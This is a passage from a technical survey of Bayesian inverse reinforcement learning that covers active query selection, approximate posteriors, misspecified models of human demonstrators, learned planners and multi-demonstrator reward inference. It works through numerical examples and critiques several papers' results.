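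The 95% confidence in step 5 applies to each check separately, so a robot that checks after every demonstration has many chances to stop because of a lucky set of samples. Drawing more samples before the final decision would reduce this risk.

### Asking where the risk is highest

In active querying, the learner chooses a state and the demonstrator acts from there, either for one step or for a whole trajectory. The likelihood needs no correction for how the learner chooses states, because it is the probability of the actions given the visited states.

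*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) introduced ActiveVaR, which calculates the value at risk (VaR) of the policy loss separately for each starting state. It selects the state with the highest VaR for the next demonstration and repeats this until every state's VaR is below a threshold. The posterior samples already come with optimal Q-values, so choosing the next state takes little extra computation.

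The number of demonstrations saved by choosing queries carefully varies widely. In a gridworld with a barrier, random queries needed 3.45 times as many demonstrations as ActiveVaR to bring the worst-case loss below 0.01. In Trinh and colleagues' gridworld and driving tasks, the same selection criterion reduced the number of states needed by only 13%. Brown and colleagues point out that random queries do well when informative states are common, so careful choice helps less.

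Querying the state with the highest risk can reduce the error less than querying another state. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with two states. In the first, one action earns 2 and the other −2, and both lead to the second state. There, one action earns 10 and the other −10, and the episode ends. The learner doesn't know which action is which in either state. With γ = 0.9, the policy could lose up to 22 from the first state and 20 from the second, so ActiveVaR queries the first. If a query reveals the better action and episodes start in either state equally often, this lowers the expected loss from 10.5 to 9.5, while querying the second state would lower it to 1. The problem arises because each query reveals the action for only one state, whereas a full trajectory from the first state would reveal both.

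### Asking where the information is

Another approach is to choose the query with the largest expected information gain (EIG), the average amount by which the answer will reduce uncertainty about some target. If the target is the reward, the gain from a trajectory τ is the average of

ln P(τ|R) − ln P(τ),

over rewards R from the posterior and trajectories that a demonstrator pursuing R would produce. P(τ) is the trajectory's probability averaged over the whole posterior.

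Suppose two rewards are equally likely. In state A, the demonstrator would go left 90% of the time under the first reward and 10% under the second. In state B, the demonstrator would go left 50% of the time under either reward. Before we know the reward, the chance of going left is 50% in both states, but observing the action in A provides 0.53 bits of information about the reward, while observing it in B provides none.

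An earlier method by Sehee Kweon and colleagues queries the demonstrator wherever their next actions are hardest to predict, even if those actions would reveal nothing about the reward. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tested it in a gridworld with a "jail" square where every action has the same effect. The method chose the jail for every query and gained no useful information. The information-gain criteria led to an optimal policy within ten queries in all 16 runs.

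If we only want a good policy, we don't need to know exactly how bad a bad action is. The paper's second criterion, PAC-EIG, therefore targets errors in the current policy. In each state, it classifies every alternative to the policy's action as no better, better by less than (1−γ)ε, or better by at least (1−γ)ε. If no alternative falls into the last group, the policy loses less than ε in total. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which here means that the posterior probability of losing ε or more is at most δ.

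The paper proves a limit on the expected number of queries needed to reach this goal. As long as no policy meets it, there is some state where observing one more action provides an expected gain of at least

δ(1 − e^(−β(1−γ)ε))² / (4k²(k−1)³n)

for n states and k actions. The total uncertainty at the start is at most nk(k−1) ln 3, so dividing this by the minimum gain limits the expected number of queries. The proof assumes an exact posterior and a demonstrator who follows the Boltzmann model with a known β.

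The limit is extremely loose. For a 10×10 grid with five actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, it allows about 9 × 10¹² queries. In the paper's experiments on such grids, a version of PAC-EIG reached the goal within 50 queries. The theorem is useful mainly because it shows that the criterion can't get stuck querying an uninformative state, as the earlier method did in the jail.

The version of PAC-EIG that needed 50 queries weights each possible error by how often the policy visits the state. On these grids, episodes could start in only two squares and each query revealed one action, and the policy's true loss was zero by the 50th query. Unweighted PAC-EIG, information gain about the reward and ActiveVaR all had higher losses, which were similar to one another. On 8×8 grids where episodes could start anywhere, ActiveVaR roughly matched both information-gain criteria, and all three did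 better than random queries. In these tests, giving less weight to states that the policy rarely visits therefore made more difference than whether queries were chosen by risk or by information gain.

Some parts of a reward can't be learned from any demonstration in a given environment, whatever the starting state. Villin and colleagues instead choose the environment's transition probabilities, for example by changing the friction of an object that a robot has to move. Their method first tries each available environment in turn, then picks the one that provides the most information about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the comparison methods to learn rewards that transferred equally well.

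### Queries based on approximate posteriors

These criteria calculate risk or information from the posterior, so errors in the posterior can waste queries. Bajgar and colleagues (2026) tested this on random gridworlds. Each method started with one demonstration and could ask for up to 30 more, each at most five steps long. Every method chose starting squares by expected information gain about the reward.

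QVIRL did nearly as well as ValueWalk, although its predicted actions differed noticeably from ValueWalk's on the fixed datasets. Choosing a query only requires ranking the starting squares, so moderate errors in the posterior may not change the choice. AVRIL did much worse and stopped improving after about ten queries. It also needed extra computation, because the criterion requires a distribution over Q-values and AVRIL has only one Q-function. Bajgar and colleagues had to sample rewards from AVRIL's posterior and run value iteration on each, which required the planning that AVRIL was designed to avoid.

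They suggest that AVRIL's uncertainty doesn't change enough as demonstrations arrive. This is consistent with its standard deviations depending largely on λ rather than on the amount of data. Where AVRIL is confident but wrong, the criterion assigns little value to requesting more demonstrations. An overconfident posterior understates the error even with a fixed dataset, and in active learning it can also prevent the learner from collecting the demonstrations that would correct it.

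However, AVRIL's estimates are also poor on fixed datasets, so it might have stalled even with well-chosen queries. Running AVRIL and ValueWalk on the demonstrations that the other requested would distinguish between the two explanations.

For AVRIL, about 20 of the 30 demonstrations brought no further improvement. Better uncertainty estimates take more computation, but only modestly more on small problems. In the PAC-EIG experiments, sampling the posterior again after each query took about five minutes on the 10×10 grids, even with MCMC. If a skilled person has to provide each demonstration, avoiding 20 of them could easily justify that time.

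Sampling is much harder in larger environments, so Bajgar and colleagues tested only QVIRL on Lunar Lander. The test began with one demonstration, and each query requested ten steps of behaviour from one of 100 candidate states. Both ActiveVaR and information gain about the reward did substantially better than random queries. However, the candidates all came from the demonstrator's flights, so no query could start from a situation that a good pilot never gets into.

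## When the assumed model of the demonstrator is wrong

In most of the tests so far, the simulated demonstrator followed the model that the method assumed, and the method was often given the correct β. Real people don't follow the Boltzmann model exactly. If the model is wrong, the posterior still narrows as demonstrations accumulate, but around whichever reward best predicts the observed actions under that wrong model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that this reward is still well defined but may not be the agent's own. Computing the posterior exactly doesn't fix this, because the error is in the likelihood.

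### Three wrong assumptions about Sam

Suppose a learner knows all of Sam's rewards except the one for partying while healthy, and records only weekends that Sam begins healthy. The learner assumes that Sam has β = 1 and a discount factor of 0.8, and that Sam knows a party carries a 30% risk of sickness. Each row of the table changes one thing.

| What is different | True reward | How often a healthy Sam parties | Inferred reward | Policy loss |
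|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam considers only the current weekend | 8 | 73% | 10.50 | 4.24 |
| Sam thinks the risk of sickness is 10% | 8 | 63% | 9.88 | 4.24 |
| The learner assumes β = 5 | 10 | 65% | 9.35 | 0 |

If a party is worth 8, a healthy Sam should stay in, but the short-sighted Sam compares 8 with the 7 for relaxing and usually goes out. The learner assumes that Sam takes future sickness into account, so it infers from his choices that parties are very enjoyable. With a flat prior, the 90% interval for the value of a party is roughly 9.5 to 11.5 after 25 weekends and 10.35 to 10.65 after 1,000. Both intervals exclude the true value, and more data only narrow the interval around a wrong one.

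A learner could detect this mistake from the weekends that Sam begins sick. The short-sighted Sam parties on 88% of them, but the assumed model predicts at most 18%, whatever the value of the unknown reward. A learner who allowed a separate reward for every state and action would miss the mistake, because those rewards could be chosen to fit these frequencies too.

The overconfident Sam is harder to detect. Sam estimates that being healthy is worth 11.76 more than being sick, so believing that parties are 20 percentage points safer makes each one look 0.8 × 0.2 × 11.76 = 1.88 better. The learner adds that amount to its estimate of the reward for parties. A well-informed Sam who valued parties at 9.88 would choose every action with the same frequency, sick or healthy, so the learner cannot tell the two apart from any record of ordinary weekends.

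### When a wrong β matters

The wrong β in the last row changes the estimate but not the policy. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved more generally that if the data are unlimited and any reward is allowed, a learner who assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with the wrong β still ranks all policies correctly, because the wrong β only rescales the reward. For a closely related demonstrator, Villin and colleagues add the condition that the rescaled reward must stay within the allowed bounds.

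The 2022 paper also shows that the Boltzmann model tolerates many other patterns of mistakes if we only want the optimal policy, as long as the demonstrator takes the best action more often than any other in every state. The first two versions of Sam fail this condition. A model that assumes perfect optimality has no such tolerance.

A wrong β does more damage when the reward can't be rescaled. Suppose a demonstrator always takes the first of two actions in each of two states. Under the true reward, the first action is better by 1 in both states. Under a rival reward, it is better by 5 in one state and worse by 0.5 in the other. With β = 5, the demonstrator's choices over one visit to each state have probability 0.99 under the true reward and 0.08 under the rival. With β = 0.2, the probabilities are 0.30 and 0.35, and after 50 visits to each state the likelihood ratio favors the rival by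 about 1,000 to one. A low β makes choosing the worse action fairly likely, so the rival's wrong prediction in one state counts less against it than the large gap in the other state counts in its favor.

Topper, Velasquez and Atia ran into this problem in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) when choosing among rewards built from a fixed set of values. If they set β too low, rewards that fitted the data less well could look more plausible than the true one. If they set it too high, similar rewards had such different likelihoods that the search got stuck. They used β = 50 and smoothed the likelihood during the search.

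### Missing information, plans and habits

The demonstrator's beliefs and planning can also be wrong in ways that no single number describes. The demonstrator may also have known more than the record contains. A doctor's choice of treatment might look like a mistake because nobody wrote down something the doctor noticed at the bedside. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for the smallest changes to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions appear optimal. This measures how much missing information would be needed to explain the behaviour, but it doesn't establish that any information was missing.

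A demonstrator's planning mistakes can be just as misleading. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The obvious explanation is that the student underestimated the work, but a learner that assumes the student overvalues immediate rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night.

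Accurate predictions of behavior give limited protection against inferring the wrong reward. Suppose a runner trains for 59 days and races on the 60th. A model in which the runner enjoys training for its own sake predicts 59 of the 60 days correctly. A model in which the runner is preparing for the race, but which is slightly wrong about rest days, could easily predict fewer days correctly, although it is much closer to what the runner wants. The two models' predictions would differ greatly if the race were cancelled.

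Changing the environment doesn't always separate the explanations either. If Sam parties out of a habit Sam would rather break, a high reward for parties may still predict Sam's choices in many environments. Deciding whether the habit reflects Sam's values requires an assumption beyond the recorded behaviour. Making the record also requires such assumptions, since someone turning a video into state-action pairs has to decide whether a flinch counts as a choice.

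### When small modelling errors cause small reward errors

No model of a person is perfect, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model gives only a slightly wrong reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found conditions under which it does. They study the single reward that makes the demonstrations most probable rather than a full posterior, but with enough data and a reasonable prior, the posterior usually concentrates near that reward.

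Their main condition is strong log-concavity. As the reward parameters θ change, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards by at least some amount c everywhere, so that it has no separate peaks. They also assume that the demonstrations identify a unique reward. The bound is then

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) E[KL(π*‖π̃)],

where θ* is the true reward, θ̃ the inferred one, π* the demonstrator's action probabilities and π̃ the assumed model's, both for the true reward. The KL divergence is averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. Because the left side is a squared distance, cutting the divergence to a quarter halves the limit on the distance itself.

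The published proof treats one term as a KL divergence, although the actions in that term come from a demonstrator with a different reward. With unlimited data, a shorter argument gives the same bound. Strong log-concavity means that moving from θ̃ to θ* lowers the assumed model's average log probability by at least (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ*‖². No model can predict the actions better on average than the demonstrator's own probabilities, so this drop can't exceed the KL divergence at θ*. With limited data, the theorem defines θ* as the reward that the correct model would infer from the same demonstrations, so the bound doesn't include sampling error.

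Hong and colleagues also derive limits for a demonstrator with false beliefs about transitions and for a short-sighted one. These limits can be very loose. For the overconfident Sam, the limit on the divergence is 320, but the actual divergence is about 0.35 when Sam is healthy. Even 0.35 is a sizeable modelling error, since the assumed model predicts that a healthy Sam with the true reward would party 23% of the time instead of 63%.

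Log-concavity can fail in simple problems. In a 3×3 grid from the paper, going up is best if the unknown reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6. Seeing the demonstrator go up therefore supports two separate ranges, and a small modelling error could move the estimate from one to the other. Sam's problem also violates log-concavity if Sam uses ordinary rather than soft Q-values. At a party reward of 9.19, where the optimal policy changes, the log probability of relaxing bends slightly upwards.

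The paper gives a more extreme example of failure for continuous actions. The demonstrator picks a number between 0 and 1, and θ controls whether high or low numbers are rewarded. If θ is close to 0, the demonstrator greatly overvalues a tiny interval around 1. The only recorded action is exactly 1, so the learner infers that θ is close to 1, which is as wrong as possible. Yet the interval is so small that the demonstrator's overall behaviour hardly differs from what the assumed model predicts. Hong and colleagues argue that this is unlikely in practice, because the bias has to match the recorded action and the demonstrator would almost never choose an action in that interval.

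Their experiments all have a known true reward with one unknown parameter:

- In three 8×4 gridworlds, the agent could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or continue past lava to a goal worth 3. Moves went astray 30% of the time. One kind of demonstrator underestimated that risk, and another was short-sighted.
- In Lunar Lander, the unknown was the position of the landing pad. Some demonstrators misjudged how strongly the engines push sideways, and others hadn't finished learning to fly.
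- In a version with simpler controls, ten people supplied the demonstrations. They tended not to allow enough for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways.

In the simulated tests, the reward error rose without sudden jumps as the assumed model diverged further from the demonstrator. For the human data, the researchers trained a policy to imitate all ten people and treated it as the true demonstrator. As they gradually moved the assumed model from near-optimal flying towards this imitation, the error in the inferred pad position shrank.

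This is encouraging, but the human test followed only one path from a wrong model to a right one, and that path ended at the policy used in place of the people. A researcher improving a model of human behaviour wouldn't have that policy as a target. Having only one unknown parameter also removes most of the ambiguity that arises with a full reward table.

### Why a tiny error can still be serious

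Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They prove that the standard models give no useful guarantee if the discount factor or the transition probabilities are wrong by any amount, because the inferred reward can then be at least half the maximum STARC distance from the true one.

Sam's family of rewards shows how this can happen. Suppose Sam's true discount factor is 0.8 but the learner assumes 0.81. For any state values V, the learner can still calculate a reward that fits ordinary weekends perfectly. If V is 0 for healthy and −1,000 for sick, the rewards are about 40 for relaxing and 243 for partying when healthy, and about −595 and −273 when sick. With a discount factor of 0.81, these large numbers cancel out. With the correct 0.8, they don't fully cancel, and they leave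 a bonus of 10 times the probability of being sick next weekend. Someone who planned with this reward and the correct discount factor would party even when sick. Starting healthy, they would lose 4.17 under the true reward.

A Gaussian prior with a standard deviation of 5 would practically rule out rewards in the hundreds. Skalse and Abate (2024) acknowledge that restricting the rewards may avoid some of their negative results, if the restriction doesn't exclude the true reward. Their conclusions differ from those of Hong and colleagues' more optimistic study largely because Hong and colleagues assume that the data identify one reward, while Skalse and Abate consider the worst reward that fits the data. Skalse and Abate object that real data usually don't identify a unique reward, that log-concavity is hard to check, and that Euclidean distance is a poor measure of reward error.

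They also proved that a small change in the demonstrator's action probabilities can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. Two demonstrators with opposite preferences both act almost at random if those preferences are very weak, so a slight bias in the actions can reverse the inferred reward. This matters less if the demonstrator clearly prefers some actions to others.

### Learning how the demonstrator plans

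Shah and colleagues tried to learn the demonstrator's planning method from data instead of assuming a particular bias. They explain that some assumptions are still necessary, because Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that any behaviour fits any reward if the planner can be anything. For example, an agent that maximises a reward behaves exactly like one that minimises the negative of that reward.

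They therefore assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks, and represented the planner with a value iteration network. This is a neural network that performs a fixed number of steps resembling the sweeps of value iteration, but learns the details of each step. They tried two ways to train it:

- With known rewards, they trained the network on 7,000 tasks where they knew both the reward and the demonstrator's policy. They then froze the network and adjusted the rewards in 1,000 new tasks until its output matched the demonstrator's behaviour.
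- Without known rewards, they first trained the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent. They then adjusted the planner and the rewards together on 8,000 tasks.

The tasks were random 14×14 gridworlds with seven rewarding or penalising squares. One simulated demonstrator was optimal and five were biased. Two of the biased demonstrators gave too much weight to immediate rewards, and only one of these two anticipated its own future temptations. A third planned only a few steps ahead, a fourth was overconfident about where its moves would lead, and a fifth was underconfident. Each of the six also had a noisy version that chose actions by the Boltzmann formula, which made twelve demonstrators.

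The score is the true reward collected by planning with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. Each of the first two columns averages the paper's results over six demonstrators.

| Method | Without noise | With noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact soft value iteration | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |
| Network, trained with known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Network, trained without known rewards | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
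| Network, assuming an optimal demonstrator | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network, assuming a Boltzmann demonstrator | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |

For the optimal demonstrator, exact planning scored 98.1% and the network trained with known rewards scored 86.9%. Training the planner and rewards together, as described above, scored 88.5%. The text gives 86.2% for this method, but the detailed results list that figure under a variant that trains the two in turn. The approximate planner scored about 10 or 11 percentage points lower than exact planning, possibly because ten steps are too few to carry information along the longer routes on these grids.

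Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. That is true for the demonstrators without noise, where exact planning did better even though its model didn't include their biases. They suggest that the tasks were forgiving, because a learner that identifies the best square can go there and stay, whatever route the demonstrator took. Over all twelve demonstrators, however, both learned planners beat the exact one. The exact planner's score fell to 8.7% for the demonstrator that was noisy but otherwise unbiased.

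That collapse is surprising, since a wrong noise level alone should only rescale the reward. One possible cause is that the exact planner used soft Q-values while the noisy demonstrators used ordinary ones. The search for rewards may also have failed to find the best fit. An exact planner with its noise level fitted to the demonstrator would have been a fairer comparison. Without it, we can't tell whether the networks did better by learning biases or by learning the amount of noise.

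Starting from an optimal planner was essential when the rewards were unknown. Without it, the two variants scored 2.6% and −3.9%, about what we would expect if the method couldn't distinguish a reward from its negative.

### Inferring beliefs along with the reward

A narrower approach assumes that the demonstrator plans well but may have false beliefs about the environment. In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023) infer the reward together with the transition probabilities the demonstrator believes in. Their prior favours beliefs that make the recorded transitions likely, and a parameter λ controls the strength of this preference. They look for the most probable combination of reward and beliefs rather than computing the whole posterior.

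For the overconfident Sam, a reward of 8 with a believed risk of 10% predicts the same actions as a reward of 9.88 with a believed risk of 30%, so the result depends on the prior. A large λ favours the true risk of 30% and therefore gives the wrong reward, while a small λ leaves both explanations plausible. To find the right reward, the learner needs independent evidence about Sam's beliefs, such as Sam's own estimate of the risk.

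Wei and colleagues compared their estimates with a known reward on a 5×5 grid, using 100 trajectories towards a goal in one corner. They expressed the reward as a probability for each square, and the true reward had all its probability on the goal. The goal and the three squares around it received 95% of the estimated probability with λ = 0.5 and 93% with λ = 10. They received only 51% with λ = 0.001 and 55% with a method that estimated the transitions first and then kept them fixed.

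This demonstrator had accurate beliefs, so the test favoured a large λ and didn't show whether the method can correct a false belief. The paper leaves biased human demonstrators to future work. Its larger tests, on simulated walking and running robots, report only the return of the learned policies. The two versions of the method did best in six of nine settings, which is evidence of good imitation but not of an accurate reward.

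### Several demonstrators, or a reward with memory

A dataset can also mislead because it mixes people who want different things. If half the demonstrators always turn left and the other half always turn right, a single reward makes them look like one person who doesn't care. In 2012, Choi and Kim proposed a Bayesian model that infers how many different rewards there are and which trajectories belong to each. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, built a version that runs on several processors. Each sweep has two parts:

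1. For each trajectory, choose between the existing groups and a new one. An existing group is more likely if it already has many members and its reward explains the trajectory well.
2. For each group, propose a small change to its reward, and accept or reject it by comparing posterior densities, much as PolicyWalk does.

The program plans for every reward it tries, so extra groups add computation. The tests used a 10×10 grid with coloured objects and known rewards. With two types of demonstrator, one attracted to red and one to blue, the program sorted all 20 trajectories correctly after 500 sweeps. With three types, it was less accurate because different types often behaved alike. Its adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for perfect sorting and about 0 for random sorting, was 0.58 on one grid and 0.48 on another.

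The method sorted the trajectories correctly but recovered the rewards poorly. With each set of weights scaled to length 1, its estimates in the two-type test were on average 1.355 from the true weights, almost as far apart as perpendicular vectors, which are separated by 1.414. The single reward from maximum entropy IRL was closer to one of the true rewards, at 1.194. Recovery was poor partly because the grid happened to contain no blue objects, so the demonstrator who liked blue could only avoid red. Katupilla and Lakshminath nevertheless describe the important weights as accurately recovered, which is hard to reconcile with an error of 1.355.

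Running the program in parallel also reduced its accuracy. In a 100-sweep test, eight processors made it 4.8 times as fast, but the sorting score fell from 0.80 to 0.14. Each processor changed the rewards slightly differently, and the program then counted copies of the same group as separate groups. Updating the rewards in one place would probably fix this.

Finally, a single demonstrator's reward may depend on what happened earlier. Someone delivering coffee earns nothing for entering the office without a cup, so a reward for the office square alone can't describe the task. Topper and colleagues handle this by adding a small memory to each candidate reward and planning over every combination of location and memory. They gave the method the size of the memory and the possible reward values, and tested it in three gridworlds with known rewards. In the coffee task, the learned policy earned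 0.68 on average and the noisy demonstrator 0.55. When one machine made better coffee, the policy earned 2.0 and the demonstrator 1.37. In a task about reaching a charging station, both earned 1.0. The inferred rewards therefore led to good behaviour, but the paper doesn't report how closely they matched the true ones.
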